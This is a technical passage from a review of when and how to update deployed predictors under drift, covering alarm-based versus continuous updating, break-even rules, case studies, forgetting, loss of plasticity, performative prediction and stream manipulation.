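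LongNAP's online version, powerNAP, trains continuously on new actions, uses each one once and never clears its memory. Shaikh and colleagues released it as a demonstration without accuracy results. LongNAP's search ranks memory entries by shared words, not age, so the memory has no forgetting factor. This should help when old habits return, but after a lasting change, entries about the old habit may keep influencing predictions.

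### Continuous updates or updates after an alarm?

A continuously updated predictor starts to adapt at once but pays for it with constant noise. An alarm-based one has no such noise while behaviour is stable, but it stays wrong until the alarm. The running average shows when each is better. Suppose the share of claims that need a second approval is 0.2, jumps once and then stays at its new value for 10,000 claims. The alarm comes from a CUSUM with the usual threshold of 9.21, after which the predictor averages all claims since the jump. These are the expected totals of squared error beyond the unavoidable part:

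| Method | Share jumps to 0.80 | Share jumps to 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 3,600 | 4 |
| Continuous, step size 0.05 | 45 | 44 |
| Continuous, best step size | 24 | 0.8 |
| After an alarm | 5 | 3 |

For the large jump, the alarm comes after about 11 claims, so waiting for it does little harm. For the small jump, the alarm takes about 7,500 claims, and a very slow continuous update does better, but a step size of 0.05 is eleven times as bad for this jump as not updating. The comparison somewhat favours the alarm, because it leaves out false alarms and assumes that both shares are known when the CUSUM is set up. Choosing the best step size for continuous updating also requires knowing the size of the jump.

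Continuous updates also change the predictor far more than necessary. With the best step size for the large jump, 0.015, the estimate moves a total of about 48 over the 10,000 claims, although the true share moves by only 0.6. This matters if changes to a deployed system are expensive. Patel (2026) proves in *When Is Tracking Affordable?* that a strict limit on total movement can make it impossible to keep up, even with perfect information about the future. In one simulation, the best setting alternated between two extremes, and one learner could move only a quarter of the distance required. Its extra loss stayed at about half the maximum however long the simulation ran, while an unrestricted learner's extra loss kept falling.

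The regret bound also depends on the form of the switching cost. If the cost is proportional to the distance moved, Zhang and colleagues show that continuous updating can still reach the best possible order of regret, $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$. If every update has a fixed cost, however small the change, the bound in *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) is of order $T^{2/3}P_T^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about three times as large for 10,000 events and a path length of 10. A fixed cost is realistic where staff have to test every new version, and it favours fewer, larger updates.

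In Neves and colleagues' tests, SAIL had poor accuracy at both sensitivity settings when it updated only after ADWIN's error alarms, probably because old examples stayed in the context for too long. Replacing the context every 300, 600 or 1,000 records was modestly better. The most accurate combination used ADWIN and the change in cluster weights, and its predictions also took less computation. Its advantage may be smaller in streams that change less, because the researchers chose streams with frequent or severe changes. It may also be smaller when true outcomes arrive late, because the clusters need them.

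Owners can also combine the two approaches. The predictor can use a small step size most of the time, which handles slow drift with little noise, and switch to a large one briefly after an alarm. In the electricity example, the larger $Q$ at the start of the lockdown had this effect. A false alarm then adds only a short period of extra noise, because the predictor continues from its old parameters instead of learning everything again.

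## When does updating restore accuracy, and when does it make no difference?

Updating a predictor removes error caused by learned patterns that no longer hold, but it also adds error because the update relies on a limited number of recent events. Updating restores accuracy only when it removes more error than it adds.

### A break-even rule

For a linear model fitted by least squares, a short calculation gives both amounts. Suppose that after a change, outcomes follow $y = x^\top\theta$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the owner refits all $d$ coefficients on $n$ events from after the change. The new estimate $\hat\theta$ has a covariance of about $\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}/n$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$. Its excess squared error on the next event is

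$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top(\hat\theta-\theta))^2\big] \approx \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma\,\frac{\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}}{n}\right) = \frac{d\sigma^2}{n}$$

Each coefficient adds $\sigma^2/n$, whether or not it needed to change. If the frozen model has an excess error of $\Delta$, refitting is better only when

$$n > \frac{d\sigma^2}{\Delta}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, estimating ten coefficients takes about 100 events, and estimating a thousand takes about 10,000. The approximation assumes that $n$ is much larger than $d$. For normally distributed inputs, the exact added error from estimating the coefficients is $d\sigma^2/(n-d-1)$, which raises the required numbers of events to 111 and 11,001.

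The owner doesn't have to discard the old coefficients. If the owner averages the old and new ones, with weight $w$ on the new, the expected excess error is

$$(1-w)^2\Delta + w^2\,\frac{d\sigma^2}{n}$$

At the break-even point, the two sets of coefficients are equally good, but weighting them equally halves the excess error. Fine-tuning and the Kalman filter have a similar effect because they start from the old parameters.

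Updating fewer coefficients also adds less estimation error. Suppose ten coefficients out of a thousand account for four fifths of the excess error. Refitting only those ten beats the frozen model after about 125 events. Refitting all thousand beats refitting the ten only after about 50,000 events.

A similar rule holds for a table of counts that predicts the next event. If a history has $k$ possible next events and has occurred $n$ times since the change, estimating its probabilities from those occurrences adds about $(k-1)/2n$ to the log loss, with natural logarithms. If there are eleven possible next events and the old probabilities add 0.1 to the loss, relearning breaks even after 50 occurrences. A history that makes up 1% of the stream takes 5,000 events to occur that often.

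The rule is only a rough guide for neural networks, because the number of parameters greatly overstates how much a small update has to learn. Events that resemble their neighbours also contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so updating takes more events to break even.

### A large break with a known date

The French lockdown of 2020 was a favourable case for updating, because the change was large and sudden and everyone knew its date. Obst and colleagues trained their demand models on data from 2012 to August 2019 and compared several ways of adapting them. The table shows the average percentage error. "Jump" means that they set the Kalman filter to allow for a large change on the first day of the lockdown period.

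| Method | 1 Sept – 15 March | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Frozen model with a correction for recent errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Exponential forgetting | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter, constant coefficients | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, constant coefficients, jump | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Kalman filter, drifting coefficients | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
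| Kalman filter, drifting coefficients, jump | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Transfer from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Transfer from Italy, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Weighted mix | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Weighted mix including a "Saturday" model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Kalman filter with drifting coefficients and a jump cut the frozen model's increase in error by about 61% in the first month and 87% in the second period. The frozen model's error also fell between these periods, from 4.83% to 3.12%, without an update. Behaviour had settled by then, and the model's inputs include demand from the previous day and week, which reflected part of the change. Anyone who looked only at an updated model's error over time would have credited the update with this improvement too.

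How quickly the model updated mattered as much as whether it updated. The filter that assumed constant coefficients processed every new observation, but after eight years of data it hardly reacted to them, and its error was almost the same as the frozen model's. Allowing the coefficients a single jump cut that error from 4.81% to 2.79%. With drifting coefficients, the filter achieved a little over half of its total improvement without being given the date.

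The break-even rule helps explain why adapting only ten coefficients worked so well. Each half-hour of the day has its own model, so each model gets only one new observation a day. The frozen model's root-mean-square error rose from 1,085 megawatts before the lockdown to 2,961 in the first month. If the earlier error was all unavoidable noise, the excess $\Delta$ was about $6.4\sigma^2$. By the exact formula, refitting ten coefficients from scratch would then beat the frozen model after about 13 days. Refitting a hundred would take about 117 days to do so, longer than both lockdown periods together. The filter didn't have to wait until day 13 because it started from the old coefficients.

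Fine-tuning could change every coefficient, but in the evening model the researchers examined, it changed only those for past demand. During lockdown every day resembled a Saturday, so demand no longer jumped from Sunday to Monday. The coefficient that links Monday's demand to the day before fell, and the one for Saturday rose.

Data from a similar place can help before local data exist. Italy locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues fine-tuned a model of Italian demand, scaled the changes in its coefficients to French demand and added them to the French model. In the first two days, this transferred model's typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the best Kalman filter and 3,005 for the frozen model. Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and in the second period the transferred model's error was almost twice the frozen model's. Once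 the researchers also fine-tuned on French data, the Italian data made little difference to the monthly average errors.

The "Saturday" model, which treated every day as a Saturday, was poor on its own, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. But it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much, so adding it to the weighted mix cut the mix's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. The researchers added it because lockdown days looked like Saturdays, which an owner might not have noticed in the first days. The differences between the best methods are also too small to rank them based on one lockdown in one country.

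In a much smaller case, Kayacık, Just and colleagues (2014), in *Data Driven Authentication*, built profiles of phone users from how often each app, wireless network and other signal occurred at each hour and place. The phone scores current behaviour against the profile and asks for a password if the score is low. When one user moved to another city, the score fell and stayed low under the old profile. Updating that profile worked about as well as training a new one, and gave slightly higher scores in the first few days, perhaps because the user kept some habits after the move. Slow drift was harder to notice. In another long recording, a user's score fell by half over six months.

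### Business processes

Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2021), in *How do I update my model?*, compared four strategies for maintaining a model that predicts how a case will end, a longer-range task than predicting its next step. They sorted the cases by start date, trained a random forest on the oldest ones and tested on the latest 20%. The strategies were to leave the model alone, retrain it on old and new cases with its old settings, retrain it and search for new settings, or update it incrementally with the new cases. These settings, such as the size of the trees, are chosen before training.

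These are AUC scores for five of the twelve outcomes, with 40% of cases in the original training data and another 40% available for the update. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Outcome | No update | Retrained, old settings | Retrained, new settings | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm subsidies, document steps | 0.543 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Hospital treatment, a follow-up test | 0.781 | 0.935 | 0.919 | 0.902 |
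| Simulated loans, fast completion | 0.805 | 0.698 | 0.854 | 0.841 |
| Building permits, missing data | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| Bank loans, cancellation | 0.509 | 0.511 | 0.514 | 0.560 |

The farm subsidy log contains a known drift. With only 10% of cases in the original training data, updating the model raised its score from 0.532, which is near chance, to 0.999. Such a high score suggests that the new pattern was very easy to learn once the model was trained on it.

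On the simulated loans, retraining with the old settings lowered the score from 0.805 to 0.698. Rizzi and colleagues attribute the drop to settings that suited the old data but not the new. That may not fully explain the drop, because the incremental model also kept its old settings and scored 0.841.

Updating barely improved predictions of loan cancellations. The frozen model and both retrained models scored close to chance, which suggests that the early steps of a case contain little information about whether it will be cancelled. Updating also made little difference in one building-permit task, where a model trained on the oldest 10% of cases already scored 0.928 because those cases happened to resemble the test cases.

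These results do not show whether the gain came from newer data or from more data. The hospital log has no known drift, yet scores on it rose as much as one would expect after a serious change. The retrained models for this log learned from twice as many cases as the frozen model in one setting and eight times as many in the other. Training a model on the same number of older cases would have shown how much of the gain came from using newer ones.

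The time an update took varied much more than its benefit. On the farm subsidy log, with the small original training set, an incremental update took about 7 minutes and retraining with the old settings took 42 minutes. Building a new model with a full search for settings took almost 75 hours.

For next-step prediction, Pasquadibisceglie, Appice and colleagues (2023), in *DARWIN*, combined updating with a detector. They trained a neural network on the first 10% of a stream and ran ADWIN on its errors. After each alarm, their system fine-tuned the network on the events in ADWIN's window. They compared this with a frozen network and with one retrained from scratch on the window, using test-then-train evaluation on the other 90% of the stream. Here are seven of their twelve streams:

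| Stream | Frozen accuracy | Retrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuning updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm subsidy documents | 0.080 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 349 |
| Closed problems at Volvo | 0.259 | 0.613 | 0.646 | 16 |
| Domestic travel claims | 0.568 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 63 |
| International travel claims | 0.653 | 0.743 | 0.793 | 76 |
| Travel permits | 0.585 | 0.608 | 0.650 | 153 |
| Software helpdesk | 0.801 | 0.849 | 0.849 | 10 |
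| Bank loan applications | 0.838 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 4 |

Fine-tuning was at least as accurate as retraining on eleven of the twelve streams. This fits the break-even rule, since a new network has to learn everything from the window, while a fine-tuned one keeps what it learned earlier. But fine-tuning wasn't reliably faster: on the travel permits it needed an average of 126 passes through the data per update, compared with 89 for retraining.

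More alarms do not necessarily mean that updating will improve accuracy more. On the travel permit data, 166 rounds of retraining raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, while 16 updates on the Volvo stream raised it by 39 points. Updating barely improved accuracy on the bank loan log, perhaps because 165 days of data is too short a period for much to change.

Updating brought some of its largest gains on labels that the frozen network had never seen. The travel records cover two departments in 2017 and the whole university from 2018. In the international claims, ten kinds of step appeared only after the training period, and by the published counts they make up about 24% of the later events. The frozen network could not predict any of them, so its accuracy could not exceed about 76%. The updated network reached an F1 score of 0.84 (where 1 is perfect) on the most frequent new step,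 "declaration approved by admin". The frozen network remained better on a few old steps, such as the start of a trip.

Pasquadibisceglie and colleagues did not include a network updated at fixed intervals in this comparison, so it's unclear how much ADWIN's alarms contributed. A continuously updated table of counts would also have been a useful baseline, because such tables did well in Weytjens and Weber's tests.

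### Retail demand, where retraining hardly mattered

The clearest null result comes from *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), which tested ten models on 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Two of the models ran only on the weekly data. All ten were global models, meaning that a single model learns from all the series at once. Five were standard machine learning methods, such as linear regression and boosted trees, and five were neural networks. The schedules ranged from retraining every week to training once and forecasting for a whole year.

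For forecasts of a single number, the retraining schedule made almost no difference on the daily data. On the weekly data, retraining less often improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Where accuracy fell, the loss was below 5% even with no retraining, except for CatBoost, a boosted-tree model.

Forecasts of the range of likely sales were more sensitive to how often the model was retrained. On the daily data, they got steadily worse as retraining became less frequent, though by no more than 5% to 6%. On the weekly data, accuracy was highest with retraining about every four weeks, and lower when retraining was more or less frequent. This matters to shops because they use the upper end of the range to decide how much safety stock to keep.

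Retraining monthly instead of weekly also often cut computing time by 75%, though the savings were smaller for neural networks on the daily data. For a retailer of Walmart's size, Zanotti estimates that the average cost of daily forecasts would fall from about $750,000 with weekly retraining to $250,000 with none.

The main reason for the null result is that neither dataset contains a break like the lockdown. Zanotti describes demand in both as stable and warns that the findings may not hold where it isn't. Two features of the design also made retraining less important. The machine learning models receive recent sales and moving averages as inputs, so even without retraining they can follow a product whose sales are rising. Each retraining also used all past data, not just a recent window. One more week adds less than 1% to a history of at least 730 days, so the new model could hardly differ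 from the old one. If demand had changed suddenly, this kind of retraining would have been slow to adapt.

A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), measured how much a forecast for the same date changes from one day or week to the next. Large revisions disrupt orders and deliveries even if accuracy stays the same. The study added 2,557 daily series from finance, economics and other fields. With less retraining, most models' single-number forecasts became steadier, and their accuracy stayed within 5% of what it was under the most frequent schedule. The steadiness of the forecast ranges did not change on the daily data.

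The follow-up also tested exponential smoothing, a classical method fitted to each series separately. Its forecasts also became more stable with less retraining, but its accuracy fell steadily. Zanotti attributes the difference to global models learning across series, which makes them depend less on the latest data from any one series. The advice favoring infrequent retraining therefore applies to global models on stable data, not to forecasting in general.

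### Language models

Lazaridou and colleagues showed that language models become less accurate over time by comparing an older model with a newer control. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that vocabulary, topics, syntax and meaning all shifted systematically over time in three popular collections of training text. Models predicted best when their training and test texts came from neighbouring periods.

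Updating can recover some of this loss. Lazaridou and colleagues tried dynamic evaluation, which continues to train a model on new documents as they arrive. A model updated through 2019 predicted text from 2018 and 2019 better than the outdated model did. It was worse than the outdated model on text from before 2018, and the gap grew with the age of the text. Such an update helps when the model only needs to predict new text, but it may not help when users also ask about older material.

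Retraining a large model from scratch is extremely expensive. Developers can instead continue the original training on newer text, which is called continual pretraining. Li and colleagues compared this with retraining from scratch every two years on their monthly web collections. With suitable learning rates and some old text mixed in, continual pretraining performed about as well and needed 2.6 times less computation. Without the old text, the models forgot much of what they had learned from earlier pages. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) identifies this forgetting as the main risk of continual pretraining and describes mixing in old data as a simple remedy that often works.

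Test-time learning updates the model while people are using it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it as any method in which a deployed model uses its inputs, and any feedback, to change its stored state, then uses the new state in the same deployment. Zanotti's retail results and the security model Tiresias, whose precision rose for months without an update, show that a frozen model does not always degrade. The survey therefore overstates the case for test-time learning when it says that degradation is inevitable.

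The gains from test-time updates depend on what the model learns from. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) let models update their parameters over streams of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Updating on real text could improve predictions, but the same kind of update on text the models had generated themselves made their predictions of human-written text worse.

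A lower loss after an update also doesn't prove that the model has learned new facts. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) notes that a long text contains plenty of evidence about what comes next, so a model can adapt to the text without being able to answer a question about it later. The paper recommends testing whether new knowledge survives rewording, delay and conflicting information, and comparing a model that keeps its updates with one that is reset. This objection matters for an assistant that answers questions, but if a predictor's only task is to guess the next event, a lower loss on later events is the improvement its owner wants.

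Many updates may also be unnecessary. *COMPASS* (2026) describes a system that updates a multilingual language model when the subjects of users' questions change. In a simulation with five periods, its most sensitive setting triggered 12 updates, 8 of them while the mix of subjects was stable. A higher threshold avoids many of these updates, and the paper recommends a default threshold three times as high.

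### Conditions for a gain

The size of the excess error explains much of the contrast between electricity and retail. In the first month of lockdown, the French electricity model's excess error was about 6.4 times its earlier squared error. In retail, a typical error 5% above that of the retrained model corresponds to a squared error only about 10% higher, so even a perfect update could have removed little error. An owner can therefore expect little benefit from updating if a newly trained model is barely better than the frozen one, even when a detector reports many changes.

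Even when the excess is large, updating does not restore accuracy if the update has too few examples of the new behaviour. In the international travel claims, "declaration approved by admin" occurred 5,037 times after the training period, and the fine-tuned network learned to predict it well. "Declaration rejected by budget owner" occurred only 40 times, and none of the strategies predicted it correctly. Updating can also fail when there are many examples. "Declaration rejected by admin" occurred 1,549 times, but the fine-tuned network scored only 0.04 on it. The earlier steps of a claim may not indicate whether an administrator will reject it. In that case, the network would need a new input, such as the amount claimed or whether a receipt is missing.

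The new behaviour also has to last long enough for the update to pay off. Suppose it lasts for $T$ events and the owner refits the model once, after $n$ of them. The total squared error saved is

$$(T-n)\left(\Delta - \frac{d\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

which is largest at $n = \sqrt{T d\sigma^2/\Delta}$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the best time to refit ten coefficients is after 1,000 events, and doing so saves 81% of the frozen model's excess error. With a thousand coefficients, no refit from scratch saves anything, because the model breaks even only when the behaviour is about to change again. The owner of such a model can adapt fewer coefficients, start from the old ones or keep the frozen model.

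## How can updating make a predictor worse?

Even an update based on plenty of data can do harm. The data may be faulty or reflect temporary conditions, the model may lose old knowledge or its ability to learn, and its predictions may change the behaviour it learns from next. Researchers have measured both kinds of loss in many training experiments, though often on artificial tasks. The evidence on feedback between predictions and behaviour is mostly theory and simulation, and most of the numbers below on faulty data, manipulation and harm to users come from worked examples.

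### Noise, passing anomalies and faulty data

Zanotti's weekly retail forecasts became more accurate with less retraining, and one possible reason is that frequent retraining fitted the models to noise. Unsuitable settings can reduce accuracy more, as they probably did with Rizzi and colleagues' simulated loans.

Updating in response to a brief anomaly can make a predictor worse if the update outlasts the anomaly. Suppose 20% of expense claims need a second approval, and the share jumps to 80% for just 20 claims before returning to 20%. A CUSUM with the usual threshold raises an alarm after about 11 claims. If the owner retrains on those 11 claims and doesn't update again until 1,000 claims after the anomaly, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable part adds up to about 380, compared with 7 for the old model. With continuous updating at a step size of 0.05, the total would be about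 9, because the estimate returns to normal by itself. The owner can limit the damage from retraining by keeping a copy of the old model and restarting the detector with the new model's error rate as its baseline. The detector would then raise an alarm about 11 claims after the return to 20%, and the owner could switch back to the old model.

Faulty data are harder to catch, because the update looks like a success. Suppose electricity demand depends on the temperature, and a damaged thermometer starts to add random errors as large as the temperature's own variation. The frozen model's errors rise, a detector raises an alarm, and retraining halves the coefficient on temperature because the readings have become less informative. These are the squared errors if the temperature has a variance of 1, its true coefficient is 1 and the unavoidable noise has a variance of 0.2:

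| Model | During the fault | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Retrained during the fault | 0.70 | 0.45 |

During the fault, the updated model scores better than the frozen one in test-then-train evaluation, but after the repair its error is more than twice as large. If the fault is in the recorded outcomes, the update can look just as good even though the true errors rise immediately. Owners should therefore check the data feed against a second source before retraining, and leave the faulty period out of later training data.

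A lasting flaw in the data can also hide a real change. Lalletti and Teso (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift*, altered a stream of coloured shapes whose labels follow a new rule every 10,000 records. They set the label to 1 whenever a shape was green or square, which gave the models a shortcut that never changed. With naive Bayes, a detector that monitors which inputs a model relies on then raised only one alarm for the three changes, and it was late. The detector did better with logistic regression. Their remedy is to show an expert which inputs the model uses and scramble the irrelevant ones in the training data. This uncovered several more changes and required asking the expert at most 106 questions in 40,000 records. The test is preliminary and rather severe. If all shapes and colours are equally common, the alteration fixed the labels of five ninths of the records, which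 removed much of the change from the data.

### Forgetting patterns that return

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old knowledge when a model trains on new data. It does harm only if the old behaviour returns, as it does in the many processes that are seasonal. In *Chameleons do not Forget*, Hassani, Verbeek and van Straten (2026) measure forgetting in next-step prediction as the gap between a model's accuracy when a behaviour first occurs and when it returns. The gap can also widen because the behaviour has become harder to predict. Running a stored copy of the old model on the same events helps to distinguish the two causes.

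The usual remedy is replay, or mixing in old data, which Li and colleagues found necessary for their monthly updated language models. The table shows how much it helped their three-billion-parameter models. Losses are relative to their reference model, so lower is better. The last two columns show losses on documentation for two programming libraries, in versions older than the model's latest training data.

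| Update method | Older web pages | Newest web pages | PyTorch | NumPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | −0.020 | 0.054 |
| Half new, half old data | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.035 |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| Penalty for changing outputs | 0.082 | −0.011 | −0.028 | 0.059 |

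Using old data for half of each update removed most of the forgetting but slightly worsened predictions on new pages. Drawing equally from every month removed slightly more forgetting, but by the end less than 1% of each update came from the newest month. Replay helped with NumPy, which dates from 1995, but hurt with PyTorch, released in 2016, because many of the replayed pages were older than the library. The right amount of replay therefore depends on how quickly the subject changes.

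Training a predictor on new tasks can make it worse at earlier ones, but replaying a few stored examples from the earlier tasks can prevent most of this forgetting. In *RIFAR*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict a simulated robot's next actions on six tasks and then on four more, one at a time. On one set of tasks, the forgetting score, which measures lost success on earlier tasks, was 99.3 without replay. It fell to 15.8 with three stored demonstrations per task, 4.9 with ten and 4.6 with fifty. A penalty for changing important parameters reduced it only to 97.5.

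Storage limits or privacy rules may prevent an owner from keeping old data. The model can then generate its own examples of old behaviour, but many will be wrong. When Lin and colleagues executed robot demonstrations generated this way, only 44.0% succeeded. After a second model removed those whose actions didn't match the predicted images, 76.9% of the rest succeeded. Screened replay with a few stored opening moments from each task gave a forgetting score of 7.5, slightly worse than the score with ten real demonstrations.

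Storing old models avoids both problems, and recognising a returning behaviour takes much less data than relearning it. In the earlier table of counts, relearning a rare history took 5,000 events to break even. If a stored table's log loss is 0.1 per event lower than the current table's, the odds in its favour reach 20 to 1 after about 30 events, because every event provides evidence, whatever its history.

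Hassani and colleagues' method keeps separate knowledge for each behaviour within one network. It adapts DualPrompt, an image-classification method that learns extra inputs, called prompts, with one set shared by all tasks and a separate set for each task. When a new case arrives, DualPrompt picks the task whose stored key is most similar to that case. On three synthetic and two real process datasets, the adapted method matched or beat five alternatives. Training the original DualPrompt requires knowing which task is current, which the owner of a live stream may not know.

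### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses. Standard networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly better than a linear model, and some were worse.

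In a second test, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a growing number of image classes and compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. The original network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate at 100. An owner can make the same comparison by training a new model on the data used for the updates. If the new model predicts better, the old one's training history may be reducing its accuracy.

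Two remedies worked well in the photograph tasks. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Continual backpropagation did best. It resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random values at each training step.

Language models lose plasticity too, but much more slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each time, for up to 48 rounds. After each round they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. Larger models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, then every model got worse. The onset fits a power law in the number of parameters $P$:

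$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.827}$$

where $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning starts to deteriorate. Doubling the model's size delays the onset by only about 77%. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts an onset after 1.8 trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation to three times the largest size they tested.

Few business predictors train on nearly that much data. If the formula held for business events, a model with five million parameters that trained once on each of 1,000 events a day would take about 60,000 years to reach the onset. Repeated passes through the same data would make the onset come sooner, and the photograph results show that small networks can fail much sooner on a series of unrelated tasks.

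How abruptly the tasks change also matters. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained a small network to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. Its accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When they moved from one set of labels to the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed close to perfect. They suggest that the usual tests exaggerate the problem, and that owners can soften a sudden change by phasing in the new data. But abruptness can't be the only cause, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found the same decline in three small models trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages.

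The remedies don't work for every model. In Liu and Mou's tests, L2 regularisation protected a large image network but not a small one or a text model. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that no single factor explains when the problem begins. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In their 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become almost inactive, but their 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity without a continuing rise in such units.

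It is also unclear how often the damage is permanent. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) describes states that a network provably can't leave through ordinary training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again can restore much of a network's ability to learn. If that fails, the owner can still train a new network.

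### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The next update then learns from loans that the last model influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study such feedback by letting the distribution of the data, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, depend on the deployed model's parameters $\theta$. The loss the owner actually experiences is the performative risk:

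$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Retraining ignores the influence of the new model, because it minimises the loss on data produced under the old one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. A stable model may not be the optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk.

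Their example is a coin whose chance of heads depends on the prediction. Suppose that chance is 0.70 plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 0.50. A model trained before anyone acted on predictions gives 0.70, which raises the true chance to 0.74. Repeated retraining moves the prediction to 0.74, then 0.748, and eventually 0.75, where it matches the true chance. The expected squared error there is 0.1875. A prediction of 0.83 would have a slightly lower error, 0.1833, even though the true chance would be only 0.77, because the exaggeration makes heads more likely and the coin easier to predict. A bank could lower its prediction error in the same way by pushing risky borrowers into default, so a predictor with low performative risk can still be bad for the people concerned.

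Retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, much as a forecast traffic jam might not happen because drivers avoid the road. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0, and it is wrong every time, while a constant prediction of one half would have a quarter of the squared error. More frequent retraining would only make the predictions alternate faster.

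Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the data or the parameters. It must be strongly convex, with a curvature of at least $\gamma$. And a change of one unit in the parameters must shift the data by at most $\varepsilon$, where

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

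Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was. If any one condition fails, convergence is not guaranteed (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey), and there are cases in which retraining never converges. Neural networks generally don't have a strongly convex loss, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

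Repeated retraining can even converge to the worst possible model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example with the loss $-\beta\theta z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$, where deploying a model with parameter $\theta$ changes the data to $z = \varepsilon\theta$. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$, a deployed model with $\theta = 1$ has a loss of −0.25. Retraining gives $\theta = 0.75$, which lowers the loss on the existing data to −0.28, but deploying the new model changes the data and the loss rises to −0.14. Each further update also passes a test on stored data but raises the loss after deployment, and $\theta$ approaches 0, the stable point, where the loss is highest.

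Miller and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how deploying the model changes the data, then choose parameters that account for that change. This requires data from deployments that differ from one another. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that including data from earlier deployments in retraining leads to a stable model in a broader class of problems. They also observed faster convergence in tests, though the stable model can still perform poorly.

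The size of these effects in real systems is much less certain than the theory. Perdomo and colleagues' main test used real credit records but simulated how applicants would respond to the model. Feedback can also make a predictor of people's next actions seem to improve. If an app puts the predicted action at the top of the screen, users may choose it because of its position, which raises the recorded accuracy. Giving a small random group of users a fixed order would show how much of the rise comes from the positioning.

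### Manipulation of the stream

People who benefit from certain predictions may change their behaviour to get them. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, applicants adjust details such as their number of credit lines without becoming more likely to repay. If the predictor also learns from the stream, people who can influence the stream can train it on misleading data. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) lists this data poisoning among the security concerns for deployed models.

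Slow manipulation is the hardest to notice, because a baseline computed from recent data shifts along with it. Suppose the owner accepts any update that raises the error rate on verified cases by no more than 0.005 over the previous version. If the owner will tolerate a total increase of 0.05, ten updates in a row could pass and together reach that limit. The owner should compare each update with the release version as well as the previous one.

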